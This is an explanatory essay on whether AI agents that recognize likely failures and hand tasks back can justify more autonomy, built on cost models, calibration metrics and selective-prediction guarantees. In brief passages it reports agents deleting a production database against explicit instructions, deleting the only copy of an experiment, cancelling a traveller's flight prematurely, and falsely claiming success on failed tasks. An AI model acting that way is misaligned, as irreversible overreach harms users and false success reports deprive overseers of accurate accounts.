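# Calibrated Abstention as a Substitute for Near-Perfect Success in Autonomous AI

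## What does it mean to rely on abstention instead of near-perfect success?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, edit files, send messages or make payments as well as write text. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much of its work to leave unsupervised. The usual measure is the success rate, by which an agent qualifies for independence by almost never failing. It might also qualify through *abstention*, which means recognizing when it is about to fail and stopping, or asking for help, before the failure does damage. If abstention works well enough, an agent with a lower success rate could deserve more independence than one with a higher rate.

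An accounts office with 100 supplier invoices to pay might choose between two agents. The first pays 95 correctly, gets the account or the amount wrong on five, and reports all 100 as done. The second is weaker and would get only 85 right if it attempted every invoice. But it returns 18 to the office unpaid: 14 that it would have got wrong and four that it would have paid correctly. It pays the other 82 and makes one mistake.

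The first agent leaves five hidden errors, and finding them means rechecking all 100 invoices. The second leaves one hidden error and 18 invoices for a clerk to handle. An office that cannot tolerate a wrong payment may well prefer the second agent, though it might not if it is short of clerks. The example also assumes that the second agent is very good at predicting its own failures, since it catches 14 out of 15 with only four needless stops.

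### Why unsupervised agents usually have to be near perfect

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task needs N steps and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pᴺ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chance of success is already below 50% at 69 steps. To finish a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent would need to get about 9,999 of every 10,000 steps right.

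Real errors are not independent, and the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the formula "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The clearest departure from the formula is in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models from mid-2026 on chains of up to 20 dependent jobs done through web interfaces. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single jobs, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-job chains. It passed 72.7%, on a small sample of 55 runs. Part of the gap is an artifact of the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate job. The other likely cause is that a model that handles the start of a given chain tends to handle the rest.

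*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,518 agent runs and used labels that marked individual steps as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, errors came in streaks. A step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. This is encouraging for abstention, because an agent that stopped at its first error would avoid many later ones. But about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake, and so no obvious moment to stop.

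Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model to illustrate the value of catching errors. In it, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive, even though the agent makes new errors at the same rate. These figures are calculated for illustration, not measured. Under the model, the agent need not make the repair itself and could hand the run to a person who does.

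Compounding errors would matter less if someone were watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time users have run 750 sessions. Experienced users still pay attention, and they interrupt the agent more often, but they depend more on noticing when something is wrong. A failed run may show few signs of error. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

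Some actions also can't be corrected afterwards. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its public interface were irreversible. Abstention helps with such actions only if it comes before them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, leaving the traveller without a flight.

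### The claim as Rabanser and colleagues state it

The idea that a system's failures should be predictable as well as rare is familiar from aviation and nuclear engineering. In February 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues) applied it to AI agents, arguing that a system with known, expected failures is "often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably". The paper cites nuclear risk assessment, which lists the ways a plant can fail and estimates the probability of each. It also cites the safe modes that many machines enter when uncertainty passes a threshold, in which they do less but remain dependable.

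They argue against relying on the success rate by comparing two agents that both succeed on 90% of tasks. One fails on a fixed, identifiable 10%, while the other may fail on any task. Only the first agent lets its owner divide the work by giving people the tasks it cannot do. For the same reason, they say, the second agent may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable working on its own.

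Even if an agent fails on the same tasks every time, people may not be able to identify beforehand which new tasks it will fail. Where they can (say, the agent always mishandles invoices in foreign currency), a routing rule solves the problem and the agent doesn't need to recognize anything. Abstention is for the remaining cases, where the warning signs appear only in the particular task or partway through the work, and the agent is the one in a position to notice them.

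In *New Paper*, the essay that announced the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for measures of reliability to appear alongside accuracy, not to replace it. They say the issue would go away in high-stakes autonomous work at somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, but they did not think agents built on language models were on track to reach that level. Below it, in their view, how an agent fails matters. Giving a weaker agent more independence for this reason is a further step, and it depends on how well the agent can sort its own tasks.

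They also treat the severity of failures separately, because an agent that flags 14 of its 15 failures is still a poor choice if the one it misses is severe enough. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

### The terms, on ten tasks

Suppose an agent handles ten invoices and states its confidence on each before deciding whether to pay it. The agent pays an invoice if its confidence is above the office's threshold of 60% and hands it to a clerk if its confidence is below that.

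| Invoice | Stated confidence | If the agent attempts it | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | succeeds | pays | correct |
| 2 | 96% | succeeds | pays | correct |
| 3 | 94% | succeeds | pays | correct |
| 4 | 92% | succeeds | pays | correct |
| 5 | 90% | succeeds | pays | correct |
| 6 | 80% | fails | pays | silent failure |
| 7 | 74% | succeeds | pays | correct |
| 8 | 66% | succeeds | pays | correct |
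| 9 | 50% | succeeds | hands back | false alarm |
| 10 | 30% | fails | hands back | failure avoided |

The agent's *raw success rate*, the share of tasks it would complete correctly if it attempted them all, is 80%. When it declines to pay invoices 9 and 10, that is *abstention*. It is also *escalation*, because the agent passes them to a clerk instead of simply halting. Invoice 9 is a *false alarm*, a task the agent handed back but would have done correctly. Invoice 6 is a *silent failure*, a failed task the agent delivered as if it had succeeded.

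*Coverage* is the share of assigned tasks that the agent completes itself, here eight of ten, or 80%. *Selective risk* is the failure rate among those tasks alone, here one of eight, or 12.5%, compared with 20% if the agent attempted all ten. A higher threshold tends to lower both. Raising it to 85% would catch invoice 6 and bring selective risk to zero, but coverage would drop to 50% and there would be three false alarms. Using a confidence threshold to decide whether to release a system's answer is called selective prediction, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1957.

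### Why calibration alone is not enough

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of stated confidence that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and actual success rate. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the standard example: it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain. Formally, E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v the forecaster uses, where p(x) is the forecast and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

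If the agent instead reported 80% for every invoice, it would be perfectly calibrated, because eight of the ten succeed. But the figures wouldn't show which two will fail. The agent would either pay all ten or hand back all ten, whatever threshold the office picked. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example of a code-reviewing agent that reports about 70% on every review, whether the bug it has flagged is real or spurious.

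Conversely, halving every confidence in the table, so that 98% becomes 49% and 30% becomes 15%, makes calibration much worse but keeps the order the same. The agent now gives even odds at best to tasks it nearly always completes, yet if the threshold is also halved, the same two invoices go back to the clerk. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) observes that changing the scores does not change the accuracy of the selected answers as long as the order is preserved.

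Researchers measure these properties in several ways. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of similar confidence. *AUROC* measures discrimination as the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

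| Confidence on the ten invoices | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 3 points | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| The same figures, halved | 42 points | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 80% on every invoice | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The ECE figures for the first two rows compare the five invoices with the highest confidence to the five with the lowest. Ten tasks are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to measure a real agent. The Brier score depends on both properties, so *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against crediting an improved score to calibration alone.

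Discrimination determines which tasks an agent should hand back first, and calibration helps the office set the threshold. An office that wants to release only payments with at least a 95% chance of being right can apply that rule directly to calibrated figures. With the halved figures, it would first have to work out from past results how often payments with a stated 48% chance are actually right. The phrase "calibrated abstention" is therefore incomplete if read literally, because calibration is useful only when the agent also has discrimination.

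### Ability, information and permission

An agent may have reason to stop because it lacks the ability, information, or permission to do a task. An agent processing invoices lacks the ability if it misapplies a tax rule even though the file contains everything it needs. It lacks information if an invoice has no order number or carries a name that two suppliers share. It lacks permission if the invoice exceeds the amount above which a manager has to sign.

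The claim that abstention can make up for a lower success rate mainly concerns cases where the agent lacks ability. A more skilful agent would apply the tax rule correctly and not need to stop, but even a flawless agent would have to ask for the missing order number and the manager's signature. An agent could always ask for both and still not know which tax rules it gets wrong.

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, recognizes the ability case by listing low confidence in the answer as a ground for abstaining, along with unanswerable questions and conflicts with human values. Tests of agents, however, tend to focus on missing information and permission. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures whether coding agents ask for help when the specification is incomplete or ambiguous. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) define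 three triggers for a pause: a required input is missing, the agent cannot confirm the state of the system, or nobody has authorized the step. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" should ask which Sarah and how much. They derive these triggers from the requirements of the operation and deliberately exclude the model's general confidence, so software outside the model can enforce many of them.

Liu and colleagues cover a wider range of situations, with eight kinds that include conflicting evidence, high stakes and risks that emerge midway. They label two of the eight "capability limitations", but these concern missing or broken tools, not the agent's own skill. Each task has a reason to stop built into it, so the correct decision is the same for all 17 models they tested. When the reason to stop is the agent's own lack of ability, the correct decision varies, because a weak agent should hand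 back a task that a strong one should finish. The only way to grade that decision is to find out whether that particular agent would have failed.

Stops in everyday use show a similar pattern. Anthropic had its model Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped itself. The most common reasons were to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for credentials or access (12%) and to get approval (11%). None of these is doubt about the agent's competence, although such doubt may be behind some of the choices between approaches.

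*APIFlow-Bench* comes closer to the ability case. It designs the individual jobs so that an agent can discover every requirement, and it lets agents ask a question or report that they are blocked. Stopping earned no credit in the ranking, so agents had little reason to do it. On the 20-job chains that at least one model could pass, 219 runs failed, and in seven of those the agent asked a question or reported that it was blocked.

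## When does an agent that abstains beat one that succeeds more often?

The answer depends mostly on what a silent failure costs compared with an escalation. Let L be the cost of a silent failure and c the cost of an escalation, including the time of the person who takes over and any delay. Let p be the agent's raw success rate and s the share of its failures that it catches before delivering them. The false-alarm rate f is the share of would-be successes that it hands back. A fraction (1 − p)(1 − s) of all tasks then end as silent failures, and a fraction (1 − p)s + pf go back to a person. The expected cost per task is

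(1 − p)(1 − s)L + [(1 − p)s + pf]c

Suppose agent A succeeds on 95% of tasks and never abstains. Agent B would succeed on 80% if it attempted every task, but it abstains on 90% of the tasks it would fail and 10% of the tasks it would complete successfully.

| Per 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly by the agent | 95 | 72 |
| Silent failures | 5 | 2 |
| Failures handed back | 0 | 18 |
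| False alarms | 0 | 8 |
| Selective risk | 5% | 2.7% |
| Total cost | 5L | 2L + 26c |

Agent B is the better choice when 3L is more than 26c, or when L is more than about 8.7 times c. If a clerk needs ten minutes for each returned invoice, the office should prefer B only if a wrong payment creates at least 87 minutes of work.

The break-even point depends heavily on the catch rate. If B caught 80% of its failures instead of 90%, it would leave four silent failures, and L would have to exceed 24c for B to beat A. Below 75%, B would leave more silent failures than A and do worse whatever the values of L and c.

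A third option is to have people do every task, at a cost of c each. B keeps 74 tasks out of 100 and gets two of them wrong, so it costs less than doing all the work by hand only when 2L is less than 74c, or L is below 37c. At these settings, B is the cheapest of the three options only when L is between 8.7c and 37c. In general, an abstaining agent can be the cheapest option at some ratio of L to c only if its selective risk is lower than the failure rate of the agent that never abstains.

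B wins because A never abstains. If A also caught 90% of its failures with 10% false alarms, it would leave 0.5 silent failures per 100 tasks and hand back 14, which is better than B at every cost ratio. The weaker agent can win only if the stronger one is worse at recognizing its own failures.

The formula also assumes that every silent failure has the same cost, and that every escalation has the same cost however many tasks are already waiting for a person. It assumes that the person always gets the task right, that the agent stops before doing damage, and that the two agents cost the same to run. And it counts every uncaught failure as silent, which is often wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that the share of failures in which agents claimed success ranged from 3% on the telecom tasks of a customer-service benchmark to 76% among coding agents that made explicit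 claims about their status. If half of each agent's uncaught failures were obvious and cost nothing, the break-even point would double to about 17c.

### How much discrimination this takes

Catching 90% of failures with 10% false alarms is a demanding standard. To express it as an AUROC, one needs an assumption about how confidence is distributed. The usual choice is two normal distributions with the same spread, one for tasks that will fail and one for tasks that will succeed. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is called d′. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, describe this as perhaps the most common model of the trade-off between hits and false alarms. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the model gives

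d′ = Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹(f) and AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

For agent B, d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and the AUROC is Φ(1.81), or about 0.965. The second invoice agent in the opening example, which caught 14 of 15 failures with four false alarms in 85, would need an AUROC of about 0.99.

The table below holds B's success rate at 80% and its catch rate at 90%, and shows the effect of weaker discrimination. The last column compares B with agent A and with people doing every task.

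| AUROC | False-alarm rate | Tasks handed back | Selective risk | L/c at which B is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 82% | 84% | 12.3% | never |
| 0.7 | 71% | 74% | 7.8% | never |
| 0.8 | 54% | 61% | 5.1% | never |
| 0.9 | 30% | 42% | 3.4% | 14 to 29 |
| 0.965 | 10% | 26% | 2.7% | 8.7 to 37 |

At 0.6, the agent hands back about 84 of every 100 tasks and still gets two of the remaining 16 wrong. To get its selective risk below A's 5%, it would need a threshold so strict that it kept only three or four tasks in every 100,000. At 0.8, a stricter threshold helps a little. When L is 20c, B's lowest expected loss is about 8% below that of either alternative.

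Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, propose calling an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99 "very strong" and one between 0.50 and 0.65 "weak". In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, simple text classifiers trained to spot false claims of success reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on the paper's two benchmarks.

The equal-spread assumption matters because two agents with the same AUROC can need very different false-alarm rates to catch the same share of failures. Gneiting and Vogel give a more general formula, in which the two distributions may have different spreads. With an AUROC of 0.8, catching 90% of failures takes a false-alarm rate of 38% if confidence is twice as spread out among successes as among failures, and 75% if the reverse is true. The second case is more worrying for language models. When confidence is widely spread among failures,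 some failures come with very high confidence, and the agent can catch those only by handing back almost everything. An office therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate at the catch rate it requires, as well as the AUROC.

### Chow's rule

So far agent B has had one fixed catch rate. An agent that can estimate its chance of success on each task can do better by adjusting its threshold to the costs. If that chance is q, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)L and escalating costs c. The agent should act only when (1 − q)L is less than c, or

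q > 1 − c/L

The rule for when to abstain is usually credited to a 1970 paper by Chow on pattern recognition. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) states it in a general form, which is to abstain when the expected loss on a case exceeds the loss assigned to rejecting it. The paper also considers users who cannot assign a loss to rejection and instead set a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. The best strategy has the same form in all three settings, where the system ranks cases by expected loss and abstains on those above a threshold.

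When L is 5c, the agent should act only above 80%, and when L is 100c, only above 99%. Under the normal model, Agent B's fixed settings are right for L = 5c. The next table shows what B would gain by moving its threshold as L rises. Costs are per task, in units of c, so having people do everything costs 1.00.

| L/c | Threshold | Agent A | B, fixed settings | B, Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
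| 5 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 98% | 2.50 | 1.26 | 0.62 |

B now overtakes A when L is about 8.2c, only slightly lower than the earlier 8.7c. B improves more when L is high, because it no longer becomes worse than human work at 37c. When L is 50c, B hands back half its tasks and makes about one silent error in 400. But this result depends on distinguishing a 98% chance of success from a 95% chance, and on the normal model holding in the tails, where data are thinnest.

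### What miscalibration does to the threshold

Chow's rule compares the agent's stated probability of success with a threshold, so it fails when that probability is wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the rule to language models and prove that a constant bias in the probability shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the right threshold is 90% and the agent overstates its chances by 10 percentage points, it acts whenever its true chance is above 80%. At L = 10c, a task with a true chance of 80% has an expected loss of 2c if the agent acts and c if it escalates.

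The damage from overconfidence grows with the stakes. If L is 100c, an agent with the same 10-point bias will attempt tasks that have an 11% chance of failure, with an expected loss of 11c each. Underconfidence wastes at most c per task, but it can make the agent useless. With the threshold at 99%, an agent that understates its chance of success by two points would never act.

Errors in an agent's confidence matter only if they change whether it attempts a task or abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. An office could also adjust the threshold to correct for a constant bias.

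A bias that varies from one kind of task to another is harder to fix. In the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's escalations implied an expected accuracy of 80% on average, close to its actual 78%. But for individual groups of cases, the implied accuracy ranged from 38 points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on content moderation, so no single threshold suits both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. An office might set separate thresholds for domestic and foreign invoices if it has enough past results for each.

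A threshold can also become outdated when the agent changes. *CURA* (2026) built an alarm for agents that operate a computer and set its threshold to limit false alarms. When a frontier model took over the planning, the same threshold produced three times as many false alarms. If B's false-alarm rate tripled to 30%, B would hand back 42% of its tasks and the break-even point would rise from 8.7c to 14c.

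Models also don't come with the right threshold built in. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models, all since superseded, decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate at about 53% accuracy, which would be the right threshold if an error were only about twice as bad as an escalation. Llama 3.3 70B escalated more than half the time even at the highest accuracies.

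Qwen3.5-9B, a small model trained to weigh errors against escalations, followed the rule almost perfectly when the prompt stated the accuracy. It had learned the arithmetic easily, but without that figure it had no good estimate to use and made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its decisions were then right only 48% to 68% of the time when an error was treated as four times as bad as an escalation.

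### Checking every step

On a long task, an agent could check for errors at each step instead of judging the whole task once. Suppose the agent, or a person it calls, catches and repairs 90% of errors as they happen. In the earlier example of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the effective error rate per step then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing the task successfully rises from about 37% to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰).

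The drawback of abstaining is false alarms. A 100-step run contains about one error and 99 correct steps, and the agent could stop needlessly at any of the correct ones.

| False-alarm rate per step | False alarms per run | Runs with at least one | AUROC needed to catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | over 99.9% | 0.965 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 63% | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9% | 0.999 |

An AUROC of 0.965 makes agent B useful when it judges whole tasks, but with the same AUROC on individual steps, it would raise about ten false alarms for each error it catches. If a person has to answer every alarm, this is probably no better for the office than having someone watch the whole run.

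*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had models check chains of reasoning one step at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged at least one step in about 82% of the error-free chains, and it correctly located the first error in only 28% of the faulty ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged only about 3% of the error-free chains, so false alarms are much less common with a strong checker.

An agent that answers its own alarms saves people's time but may break work that was correct. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, models this. Let s and f now apply to single steps, let r be the share of caught errors that the agent repairs, and let b be the share of false alarms on which its "repair" does damage. The success rate per step changes from p to

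p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)sr

Checking helps only if (1 − p)sr is greater than pfb. In the example, with 10% false alarms, the benefit disappears if about one false alarm in 11 leads to damage. If one in 20 does, the 100-step task succeeds about 55% of the time instead of 90%.

Measured repair rates are well below the example's 90%. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that command-line agents almost always checked their work and usually had good grounds when they reported an error, but they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found. If an agent caught 90% of its step errors and repaired half of those, the 100-step task would succeed about 58% of the time. Dastidar tested his own company's spreadsheet checker, which caught about 20% of faulty results and fixed about 75% of those, with no damage from false alarms. If those rates applied to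 single steps, the task's success rate would rise only from 37% to about 43%.

Agents may be able to catch more of their failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An agent that acted on all such evidence would catch 72% of failures, which is far more than agents catch now but still short of 90%.

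### When the higher success rate wins

In the simplest case, failures do little harm. When an agent drafts internal summaries or sorts photographs, L may be only two or three times c. Agent A is then clearly better, because B's 26 interruptions per 100 tasks cause more trouble than the errors they prevent.

Failures also do little harm when someone will notice them anyway. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms for two robot-control models in simulation. A failed attempt ran until it timed out, so an alarm could save only the remaining time, while a false alarm meant a reset and a fresh attempt. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3%. By the usual detection and timing measures, the alarms tested would have passed in 61 of 75 comparisons. When the losses from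 false alarms were weighed against the savings, none of them did better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

Their formula contains the ratio of failures to successes, and so does the one for office work. Giving an agent the option to abstain pays only if

f < s × (1 − p)/p × (L/c − 1)

If L = 10c and an agent abstains on 90% of the tasks it would fail, abstention is worthwhile at 95% success as long as the agent also abstains on fewer than 43% of the tasks it would complete. That limit falls to 8% at 99% success and 0.8% at 99.9%. Abstention therefore gets harder to justify as the agent improves, unless it also gets better at predicting which tasks it will fail or takes on work with higher stakes.

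Making help slower or more expensive has the same effect as making failure less harmful, because only the ratio of L to c matters. A question that a colleague can answer in a minute has a small c. If the same question comes up while a server is down and the only engineer is asleep, c may exceed the loss from a wrong guess. How much c rises when many tasks arrive at once depends on staffing.

Some systems have no help available and can only stop, so every false alarm loses a success. With the alarm from *CURA*, ending every flagged run cut the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. The formula gives the same loss, 8 tasks per 100, for agent B's false alarms. Handing the flagged runs to something that could finish them avoided the loss.

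The helper may also get the task wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a weaker model that passes work to a stronger one. If the helper succeeds with probability h, escalating costs c + (1 − h)L, and the threshold falls from 1 − c/L to

h − c/L

For agent B, a clerk who gets 5% of the returned tasks wrong raises the break-even point from 8.7c to about 15c. If the clerk gets more than about 11.5% wrong, B leaves more errors than A and never beats it. This may well happen, since the tasks an agent hands back are likely to be harder than average.

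When nobody can do the task, h is zero and escalating is never worthwhile under the formula. But the formula counts the full L when a person tries the task and fails, which is often too much. For example, signing a mistranslated contract may do far more harm than leaving it untranslated. In that case stopping is still worthwhile, with c now standing for the harm from leaving the work undone.

Finally, the agent that succeeds more often is better when the abstaining agent notices its failures only after the harm is done. If B has already sent the money or deleted the file in more than one in six of the failures it catches, it does at least as much damage as A and also hands back 26 tasks. In tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, one robot model failed 66 times on a set of deliberately altered tasks. In 32 of those failures, neither carrying on nor a scripted recovery move gave it an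 even chance of finishing the attempt at any point. A robot in a simulator can always start again, but an agent about to wire money has to judge its chances before it acts, when it has the least evidence.

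## What can selective prediction guarantee?

The calculations so far assumed that the office knows agent B's catch rate and false-alarm rate. In practice, an office has a record of past tasks, with the agent's confidence on each and whether the agent got it right. Research on selective prediction covers what guarantees about future tasks can be derived from such a record. Most of its results concern systems that label images or answer questions, and they apply only partly to agents.

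### Risk-coverage curves

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f gives an answer for any case x. The selection rule g decides whether to release it, with g(x) = 1 for an answer and g(x) = 0 for a refusal. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

coverage = E[g(x)] and selective risk = E[ℓ · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

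A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk at each level of coverage. When the rule is a confidence threshold, we can trace the curve by lowering the threshold to accept one more case at a time. Here is the curve for the ten invoices in the earlier table, from 50% coverage upward, next to the curve for an agent that fails on the same number of invoices but ranks every failure below every success in confidence.

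| Invoices the agent keeps | Coverage | Failures among them | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 1 to 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 1 to 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1 to 9 | 90% | 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| All ten | 100% | 2 | 20% | 20% |

Being stricter does not always lower selective risk. If the office cuts coverage from 90% to 60%, selective risk rises from 11.1% to 16.7%, because the agent abstains on three invoices it would have paid correctly and keeps invoice 6, which it gets wrong. With perfect ranking, an agent with raw success rate a makes no errors until coverage exceeds a. At any higher coverage c, its selective risk is 1 − a/c.

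El-Yaniv and Wiener ask whether a system can guarantee no errors and still answer some cases. They assume that one rule from a known set gives the right answer to every case. Their system keeps every rule that fits its training examples and answers only when all these rules agree. The true rule is always among them, so the system never errs. If the set of rules is finite, the share of cases it declines shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples.

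This guarantee does not hold in general for infinite sets of rules. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of cases on which any system that guarantees zero errors must decline every case. So in most applications, the user has to accept some errors and decide how many.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

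Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a procedure for a model that someone has already trained. An invoice office could follow it like this:

1. The office chooses a target selective risk, say 2%, and a confidence level, say 95%. It collects 1,000 past invoices that the agent has not trained on, and finds out which ones the agent gets right.
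2. It sorts them by the agent's confidence and tries a threshold in the middle, so that the agent keeps the 500 it is most confident about.
3. It counts the failures among those 500. Suppose there are two, a rate of 0.4%. The agent may have been lucky, so the office calculates an upper bound on the true rate, which comes to 1.8%.
4. Since 1.8% is below the target, the office lowers the threshold until the agent keeps 750 invoices. Suppose nine of these are failures. The observed rate is only 1.2%, but the upper bound is 2.6%, so the office moves the threshold back up, halfway between the first two.
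5. After ten rounds the search has narrowed to one threshold. The office reports the threshold, its upper bound and its coverage.

For n kept invoices with k failures, the upper bound b is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/10

where δ is 0.05, the chance of error that the office allows. If the true failure rate were b, the chance of seeing so few failures would be only 0.5%. The office divides δ by ten because testing ten thresholds gives it ten chances to be misled by a lucky sample.

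Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. In one version of the task, a network makes five guesses per image and needs only one to be right. They used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and a similar number to check it, with a target of 2% error and 99.9% confidence. A ResNet-50 network answered 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. With only one guess per image, it answered 26% at the same target. These networks are long obsolete, but the procedure works with any system that produces a confidence score.

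The 99.9% refers to the sample used to set the threshold. If 1,000 laboratories each drew their own sample, about one at most should get a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds the reported bound. The guarantee doesn't cover how many cases the system will answer. If the confidence score is poor, the search may end on a threshold whose bound is well above the target, so the user has to read the bound as well as the target. The guarantee is also an average over all the cases the system answers. An agent that meets a 2% target overall could still be wrong on a fifth of the foreign invoices it pays, if there are few of them.

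### Conformal abstention for language models

An image classifier gives a score to each possible label, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is a weak guide to whether the answer is right. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) instead had the model answer each question several times, judge how many of its answers agreed, and abstain if too few did. They acknowledge that this method cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence.

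They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a calibration set, here questions with known answers, to control errors on new cases. The methods make no assumption about how hard the questions are or how good the model is. They do assume that the calibration questions and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. If the system gives w wrong answers on n calibration questions at some threshold, that threshold is acceptable for a target α when

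(w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The rule effectively counts the new question as one more error. With 1,000 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the office picks the lowest threshold at which the system gives at most 49 wrong answers.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. For agent B, the matching figure is its 2 silent failures per 100 tasks, not its selective risk of 2.7%. The difference is large when coverage is low. A system that answers only 10% of questions could get half of those answers wrong and still meet a 5% target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measure errors as a share of all questions because that share can only fall as the threshold rises, which their proof requires. Selective risk can rise with the threshold, as it did for the ten invoices, and they point out that the search by Geifman and El-Yaniv may therefore miss a suitable threshold.

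The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Some sets will produce a threshold that is too low, and the office cannot tell whether it has one of them. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability for the set actually in use requires a stricter threshold. The simplest version would allow 11 wrong answers in 1,000 instead of 49, although Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions with tighter bounds.

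In experiments with Gemini Pro, a model since superseded, the method kept errors within the target. It abstained much less often than methods based on the probability of the wording on a dataset with long answers, and did about as well as them on short trivia answers. However, software decided which answers were correct. For the long answers, the paper guarantees only that the true error rate was at most five percentage points above the measured one, so a measured 5% might really be 10%.

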